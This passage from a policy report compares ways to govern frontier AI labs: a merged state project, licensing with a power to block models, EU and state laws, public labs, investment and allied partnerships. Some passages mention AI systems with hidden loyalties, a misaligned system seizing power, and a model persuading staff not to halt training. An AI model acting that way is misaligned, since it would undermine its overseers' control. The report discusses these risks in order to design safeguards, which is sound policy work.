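A merger would make some of these plots easier. Forethought points out that rival companies have the expertise and the incentive to expose a hidden loyalty in a competitor's model, and after a merger the West would have no such companies. A single project would also work more closely with the president than several companies could. Katzke and Futerman argue that people with a decisive military advantage over other countries would also have one over their fellow citizens.

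An unaccountable company is dangerous in a different way, because voters cannot remove its chief executive and it can hide what its models do. If it gained a very large lead, its lack of an army might not matter. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI, whether a company or a country, could become a world government in practice if its AI then improved fast enough. The best argument for putting such a system in public hands is that a democratic state at least has elections and courts.

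A company that plotted against the state would start without police or soldiers, and the government could arrest its managers. A president already commands the armed forces and, with a merged project, would also command the best AI. While the leading labs are close in ability, a coup seems less likely to come from several companies that the government can regulate than from one project under the president. This would be much less clear if one company were far ahead and the government could no longer control it.

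Forethought suggests ways to limit a state project's power, such as banning it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Its researchers doubt that such rules would work, because the project could ignore them once it became powerful enough. Competing companies have to keep offering useful services to survive, whereas a state monopoly would do so only while policy required it. The researchers' best guess is that a merger would be harmful overall because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain about this.

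They also dispute the claim that the labs will end up as one project anyway. Rising costs may reduce the number of labs, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue and both make a profit. Rules could also stop the leader from getting too far ahead, for example by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

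### Staff, money and customers

Writing for the R Street Institute, Thierer predicts that a state would run AI badly whatever its intentions. In his view, markets discover what works because many firms try different ideas and the bad ones fail. Under nationalisation, officials would decide which technical approaches to develop, and the industry would stagnate. He also thinks government control of information technology threatens free speech. He prefers to deal with the problems AI causes through broad taxes and general regulations.

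His argument is strong on innovation, and Forethought also thinks bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow a merged project. His argument is weaker on catastrophic risk, because customers reward a lab for a better model, while much of the risk falls on people who never bought it. Someone who thinks AGI is coming too fast for safety work to keep up might welcome a slower project, provided China did not use the delay to overtake it.

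Thierer also treats government shareholdings and outright ownership as versions of the same mistake. Senator Sanders's proposal for the public to own half of the large AI companies might well bring political control, but the government's stake in Intel brought very little.

A state project would have serious trouble recruiting researchers. Katzke and Futerman expect strict security to put off some of the best ones. Hendrycks and colleagues add that an American compound would need many Chinese nationals among its top researchers. If officials denied them security clearance, the project would lose much of its talent, and some of those researchers might join Chinese labs. The government could reduce the losses by hiring the existing labs as contractors, as it did with private companies in the Manhattan Project.

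The government might find chips easier to get. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that, on a literal reading, the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials and services. If the government took most of the advanced chips, it could stop private labs from training frontier models and would not have to buy the labs. Experts disagree about whether it could use the act this way in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

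Funding would depend on Congress. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the Manhattan Project consumed 0.4% of American economic output. The same share of a $30 trillion economy would be $120 billion, well short of the several hundred billion they expect a project with an underground data centre to cost. Congress decides much federal spending a year at a time, so a new majority could cut the budget while a data centre was half built. A private lab can also lose an investor, but it can look for another.

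A state monopoly would also have less reason to give the public good AI at a low price. Forethought suggests limiting the state project to pretraining and safety tests, and requiring it to share models slightly behind its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would preserve much of the competition Thierer values, but more organisations would hold powerful models, which would reduce the security advantage that justified the merger.

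### Safeguards inside a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards to help a merged project avoid a disaster, based on interviews with experts and on practice in other dangerous industries. She takes no position on whether the government should merge the labs.

The first is a system for reporting danger. Technical staff would report on a model at regular intervals, after each large increase in compute, and whenever it showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, which brings the president intelligence about immediate threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees who disagreed with a decision could have someone else present their case to a panel, so that their managers would not learn who had complained.

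Any technical employee could also halt a training run, much as a Toyota worker can stop the production line. A designated person would carry out the halt, and would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it persuaded them not to act. More senior staff would have to approve a longer pause. Developers would need to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptably low) before and after pretraining, before using the model internally and before giving it access to new systems.

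A civilian board of technical experts would judge each safety case, and a supermajority would have to agree before the work continued. Hastings-Woodhouse models the appointments on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. That board can only make recommendations, but she wants Congress to give the AGI board binding authority. Inside the project, auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe.

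The remaining safeguards deal with rivals and with AI that does research. A separate office would track China's progress and plan for crises, so that the people building AGI could not exaggerate the threat to justify moving faster. A government laboratory outside the project would develop ways to verify an international agreement. The project would also limit how much AI could speed up its own development. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to do at least 30 times as much checking to keep up.

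Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that following these rules would probably delay AGI, because nobody can yet make a complete safety case for a system much more advanced than existing ones. A government that had created the project to beat China would be strongly tempted to waive the rules. A state project would have one advantage here, which is that it could pause without worrying that another American lab would carry on. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

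The safeguards would protect better against accidents than against abuse of power. The board would judge whether a system was technically safe but would have no say in how the government used it. The plan for responding to a coup attempt inside the project might call for military intervention, which would help little if the president were the plotter. Hastings-Woodhouse says concentration of power needs serious attention but leaves it outside her paper.

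Davidson and colleagues address that danger by calling for audits for secret loyalties, rules against misuse and shared access to the best systems, so that no small group has them to itself. A state project could adopt these measures. But Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. After a complete merger, this would be impossible at the frontier unless the government bought from foreign labs.

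### Alignment, the lead and the law

The case for merging AI projects into one depends partly on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make an AI system do what its developers intend. If alignment is very difficult, every extra project adds another chance of catastrophe, and a single project whose leaders are willing to stop would be safer. If alignment is easy, the main danger comes from the people who control the system, and several independent projects are better.

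Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and say they have not calculated how it compares with the risk from concentrated power. Someone who put the misalignment risk at 50% could accept most of their analysis and still favour a merger. The two risks are also connected because, as a reader of *AI-enabled coups* noted in a comment, plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

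A merger would add little time for caution unless the combined chips extended the lead well beyond a few months. A lead of several years would leave far more time for safety work, but it would also give rivals their strongest reason for sabotage and the project's leaders the most power at home. A long lead therefore makes the project safer only if its leaders use the time for caution and can convince other states that they are doing so.

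The danger to democracy depends on whether the government obeys even laws that restrict it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since one court ruled against the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic and another ruled in the Pentagon's favour. The courts could hear the dispute only because Anthropic was an independent company that could sue. If the lab had been part of the government, the president could have replaced its managers, and there might never have been a case.

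## Regulation and public alternatives compared with ownership

On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published an essay calling for limits on their own industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote the more detailed one. His proposal would give the state a veto over a lab's most important decisions but leave the lab privately owned.

### Licensing, testing and the power to block

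Amodei outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test the model for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. Evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as its employees. If a new model was significantly more capable than earlier ones, the company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile summary on a conservative blog, adds that the agency could lengthen the wait and would probably make exceptions for safety research.

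The fifth part of the proposal would give the government the most power. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures companies need at each one. It could block the training or use of any model that crossed a threshold without those measures, even if the model posed no immediate danger. Amodei suggests the Commerce Department's AI testing office for this role. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that states could pass stricter laws, and that a company that followed every rule could still be liable for harm its models caused.

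In June, Anthropic had published a framework with more practical detail. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the largest developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator. Amodei compared the scheme to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before they can enter service.

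Deciding whether to block a model is harder before training than before release, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Scaling laws predict its error but not its skill at breaking into computers. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, argues in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that nobody can enforce the proposed thresholds until reliable measures of capability exist. He says Amodei concedes that these measures are still in development. But an agency can check a lab's networks and staff vetting without knowing how capable the model will be. It could refuse permission to train until the lab was secure enough to protect the finished weights, then test the trained model before anyone used it.

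Even good inspectors may achieve little if nobody has to act on what they find. Amodei's model for the embedded evaluators is bank supervision, which failed in this way at Silicon Valley Bank. When the bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems. The FAA has also made serious mistakes, such as letting Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

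The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposal but has similar doubts. He thinks a company could fairly easily mislead the government in a risk report if it wanted to. He also writes that the labs have not given their first embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A law that required this access and punished evaluators who leaked secrets would be better than a voluntary promise.

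The waiting period would slow self-improvement without stopping it. If a lab finished a stronger model every six months, a 75-day wait would keep its researchers on the previous model for about 40% of the time, but each new model would still help to build the next. Andrew Yoon, of the safety nonprofit CivAI, called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

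An American law would also leave Chinese labs free to continue. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 90-day wait that delayed the next American model by the full 90 days would use up between a quarter and half of that lead. Amodei wants to protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, ending China's remote use of data centres and making distillation harder. He supports three export-control bills that, according to The Business Times, lawmakers were trying to add to a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026. These measures might keep China behind for longer, but they would not bring Chinese labs under the safety rules.

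### OpenAI's cap and the proposed ban

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei would let capability rise as long as the safeguards kept up, but Altman and Brockman warn that people might not be able to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes the limits as flexible.

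A cap of this kind would be hard to define. A model can be far better than people at mathematics and still be poor at choosing research questions, so no single number measures the gap between models and people. The cap would also have to apply in every country, because a lab that ignored it could pull ahead of those that obeyed. Altman and Brockman value competition because it helps prevent a concentration of power, which is an argument against merging the labs into one state project.

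Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and would pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. A ban avoids judging each model's safeguards, though officials would still need to decide which systems counted as superintelligent. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, think case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear labs would carry on as before with official approval.

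### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Rules that only a rich company can afford to follow may protect it from smaller competitors. Sacks, the former White House adviser, made this charge on the day Amodei's essay came out. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute he says today's leading models use. Hot Air quotes a similar complaint, according to which the figure comes from sample legislation that Anthropic had circulated in Congress.

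Training a model with 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens would reach 10^25 FLOP by the formula for training compute, so the threshold would cover many models well behind the frontier. But under Anthropic's June framework, the rules would apply only if the developer also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Those conditions would exempt a start-up, so Sacks would have a much better case if the bill dropped them.

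Raising the threshold would instead risk missing capable models. California and New York use 10^26 FLOP, which would have missed GPT-5 if Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is right. Even the lower threshold would have missed the DeepSeek model that nearly matched Grok 4. The June framework proposes to address this by reviewing the criteria every year and eventually replacing compute with direct measures of capability.

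Anthropic's critics have better evidence in its lobbying. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's ideas, but says the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. In his essay, Amodei calls for nearly the opposite, and he has promised to make such legislation one of his priorities. Once Congress has a strong bill to vote on, whether Anthropic supports it will be better evidence of the company's intentions than the essay.

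Hot Air makes the more personal accusation that the outside auditors belong to the same social and financial circles as Anthropic's founders. It offers little proof that these ties have changed any auditor's findings, but conflicts of interest are likely in a small field. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could protect companies more than the public. A licensing law could reduce the danger by having the government choose each lab's auditor and pay for the audit from an industry-wide levy.

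Another proposal would give the industry a formal role in regulating itself. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested a body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive welcomed the idea. Such a body could hire experts quickly at industry salaries, but it could also let the largest labs write rules for their rivals unless a government agency could overrule it.

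Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, prefer a new federal agency with authority over safety tests, competition and data protection. They note that the June restriction on Anthropic ended after informal negotiations, which leave other companies no rule to follow. A single agency could consider how a rule in one of these areas affects the others, for example whether opening a corpus to rivals would spread private or hazardous material. However, an existing office could start testing sooner, because a new agency would take time to set up.

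### The European Union and the American states

The EU already has a weaker version of the power to block. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

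These powers mostly concern models that companies offer in Europe. The Act exempts pre-market research and systems used only for military or national-security purposes. A lab that built AGI in California and used it only internally might therefore remain beyond the Commission's reach, though few companies would want to give up the European market for their ordinary products.

California, where several of the leading labs work, passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in 2025. Large developers must publish a safety plan, report critical incidents to the state's emergency office and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

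SB 53 does not give the state power to block a model, and the 2025 text does not require an independent audit. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy this law but relies on another. An outside auditor could compare the published plan with what staff do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the way California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

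Anthropic also supported SB 315 in Illinois and the RAISE Act in New York. One state's disclosure or audit rule can improve practice everywhere, because a lab is unlikely to keep separate records for each state. But a state has no foreign intelligence service and no control over exports, so it can do less than the federal government about spies or Chinese labs. Congress could also override state rules, so Amodei's insistence on a federal minimum that states may exceed is important.

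### Public laboratories

A government that wants AI under public control could build its own without taking over anyone else's. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), a Vanderbilt University paper, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal propose that the government own computing centres, develop its own models, employ its own experts and regulate private AI companies somewhat like utilities. They worry that a state dependent on a few suppliers will pay too much, find it hard to switch and have little ability to judge what it is buying.

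The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports the case for a public lab. If the Pentagon had had its own capable model, it would have had less reason to threaten a supplier over two restrictions. But the public might also have had less protection, because no company could have refused to allow mass surveillance. Congress would have to decide what a public lab could do for the military and the police, and give someone outside the executive the power to check that the lab stayed within those limits.

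In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a publicly developed model whose weights and training methods are open to everyone. The developers left pages whose owners had blocked AI crawlers out of the training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute Sacks attributes to the leading American models. A project of this size can serve universities and public offices and train experts, but it doesn't give a government the strongest systems or any control over private ones.

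To compete at the frontier, a public lab would need far more chips and would have to recruit from the same small group of researchers as the companies, and it would add another competitor to the race. A better first step might be a lab that stays slightly behind the frontier and specialises in testing, since its staff would understand the models that regulators have to judge. SB 53 includes plans for a public computing cluster, which could support this work.

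Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, proposed in August 2026 that governments nationalise failing AI labs in the public interest. A failing lab would be much cheaper to buy than a successful one, and the state would acquire chips and weights that creditors might otherwise sell. But the timing of a takeover would depend on the lab's finances rather than the danger it posed. A lab close to AGI would probably have no trouble finding investors, and many of the researchers at a failing one would already have left. The proposal is a reasonable way to start a public lab, but it does little to address the fear that a profitable lab will lose control of its models.

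### Open global investment

Bostrom, who had forecast that states might nationalise successful AI projects, later proposed a way to keep them private. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by their host government, with shares open to people and institutions around the world. Foreign investors would share in the profits, so their governments might have less reason to start a rival project or sabotage the leader. The model is also easier to try than a new international laboratory because it uses existing company law and stock markets.

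Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 raised about $81 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, so an investor who bought the entire offering would have owned only about 5% of the company. Someone who invested $1,000 would have owned less than a billionth. Holdings this small can spread some of the profits, but they give most people no influence over how the company trains or uses its models. People too poor to invest would get nothing unless governments bought shares for them.

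Ownership also depends on the host country continuing to respect foreign investors' rights, and those rights would be least secure in the situation other states fear most. If AGI gave the United States a decisive military advantage, the US government could cancel foreign shares or tax away the profits, and the investors might have no effective remedy. More investment could also speed up development, and shareholders might press for early releases. The model's safety therefore depends mainly on the host government's rules, much as it would under licensing.

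### An allied partnership

Allied governments could form a partnership with the labs, in which governments share control and private companies do most of the work. Bostrom and Forethought have both considered Intelsat as a precedent. Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Eleven countries founded it in August 1964 and had a satellite in orbit by the following April. A private American company, COMSAT, managed the system and started with about 61% of the votes. On important decisions it also needed the support of members holding another 12.5%, so the United States could block these decisions but not make them alone.

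An AGI partnership on these lines could require several governments to agree before training or using a model above a set capability. That would make it harder for one president to misuse the system. The allies could also contribute their control over key supplies. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the allies withheld such supplies from any lab outside the partnership, the members could restrain those labs without buying them.

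The atomic bomb is a less encouraging precedent. British scientists helped the project, but Fuchs, the Soviet spy at Los Alamos, came to America with them. Congress cut Britain off in 1946 despite wartime promises, so allies today might reasonably ask for copies of the weights as insurance, but every copy would make theft easier. China would also remain outside, and might find a shared Western AGI project as threatening as an American one. A partnership that offered China inspections, and later membership, would be safer in this respect but much harder to negotiate.

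### Compulsory sharing and public corpora

None of these measures gives others access to a private corpus, though access would be the more direct remedy if the corpus gave its owner an unfair advantage. A court or regulator would first have to decide which data the company must share and who qualifies to receive it. Someone would then have to remove private details and hazardous material, set a price and check how recipients used the data. The existing orders against Google cover only its search data, so forcing a company to share a pretraining corpus would require a new law or a separate case.

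In the United States, a company forced to hand over its data could demand compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and a private corpus might well qualify. Copyright would be a separate problem, since Google cannot license the books it has scanned unless it owns the rights. In 2011 a judge rejected a settlement that would have let Google sell many out-of-print books, partly because competitors would not have had the same rights to works whose owners could not be found. A law to open such books would have to give every developer permission on equal terms.

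A public corpus can be built without seizing anything. In 2025 Harvard's library released 983,000 public-domain books, about 242 billion tokens, from scans that Google had made. Researchers can therefore already use part of the library that worried Dyson's readers, equal to about 5% of the estimated text in Google's scanned books. For a trillion-parameter model already trained on 15 trillion tokens, the corrected scaling law predicts that adding this text would lower the loss by about 0.0002, or a hundredth of one percent. The collection may help more if the model was trained on little old or non-English writing.

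In 2025, another group released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. They used it to train two models with seven billion parameters, which performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size. The Llama models were two years old by then, but the result shows that a small developer can build a useful system without disputed books or private mail. A government could expand such collections by paying for scanning and transcription and buying licences on behalf of everyone.

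Sharing data more widely would weaken a data monopoly, but it might also help more groups build AGI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race to AGI, more teams generally mean a higher risk of disaster. Sharing would add to this risk only if a lack of data is what keeps additional teams out. At present the barrier is more likely to be a lack of chips, so an open corpus would help universities and small companies more than it would add contenders for AGI. If public text ran short and compute became cheap, the danger would grow, and a government might prefer to give access only to licensed developers with good security.

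### Limits on personal data

Limits on personal data would reduce what a company could learn about its users, and perhaps its ability to manipulate them. The EU's Digital Markets Act prevents the largest platforms from combining personal data across many of their services without consent. American regulators can sometimes act against models as well as data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app that had misled users about its practices, delete face-recognition models it had developed with their photos. A similar order would cost a frontier lab far more, because the lab might have to retrain its model.

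Privacy rules can strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that after Europe's main privacy law took effect in 2018, the websites it studied used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. But the market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated, because many sites dropped smaller suppliers and kept Google. A limit on collecting data from other companies could likewise favour companies with a billion users of their own. Such a limit would work better alongside limits on how those companies may use the data they collect directly.

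### The options side by side

Most of these measures can work together. For example, a licensed lab could still sell shares worldwide and compete with a public laboratory. The table compares the likely effects of each measure on its own with those of full state ownership. The entries are judgements, since nobody has tried most of these measures on a frontier lab.

| Option | Theft of weights | Loss of control | Racing | Abuse of power | Cost | Legal feasibility |
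|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing with power to block | Lower if licences set strict security standards | Lower if the tests and thresholds work | Slows American labs together, but not Chinese ones | Officials could favour or punish labs, though labs can sue | Modest for the state, higher for labs | Needs an act of Congress |
| EU and state rules | Somewhat lower | Some protection, weakest for internal use | Little effect | Low risk, since several authorities share the power | Low | Already law in the EU and some states |
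| Public lab alongside private ones | One more target | Better public expertise, but no control of private labs | Adds a competitor if it aims for the frontier | Private rivals remain as a check on the state | Moderate, or very high at the frontier | Needs public funds but no seizure |
| Open global investment | No direct effect | Depends on the host government's rules | May ease rivalry between states, but extra money could speed up labs | Spreads profits more than control | Investors pay | Mostly possible under existing law |
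| Allied partnership | Better defences, but more people with access | Several governments could stop a model | Fewer Western projects, but possibly a harder race with China | No government commands it alone | Very high, but shared | Needs an international agreement and funds from Congress |
| Compulsory data sharing | No direct effect | Could spread hazardous text without good filters | Slightly worse if new labs can enter | Weakens a data monopoly | Low to moderate, with possible compensation | Possible for search data, but a full corpus probably needs a new law |
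| Public corpora | No direct effect | Little effect with good filters | Slightly worse if new labs can enter | Weakens a data monopoly | Low to moderate | Easy for old books, harder for works in copyright |
| Limits on personal data | No direct effect | Little effect | Little effect | Less material for manipulation and surveillance | Low to moderate | Strong basis in the EU, weaker in the US |
| Full state ownership | Could bring the best protection, but a merged project is a richer target | Direct power to stop work, but the same technical problems | Ends the American race if all labs merge, but may intensify the one with China | Highest risk, since one government commands the strongest systems | Possibly trillions of dollars | Needs an act of Congress and just compensation |
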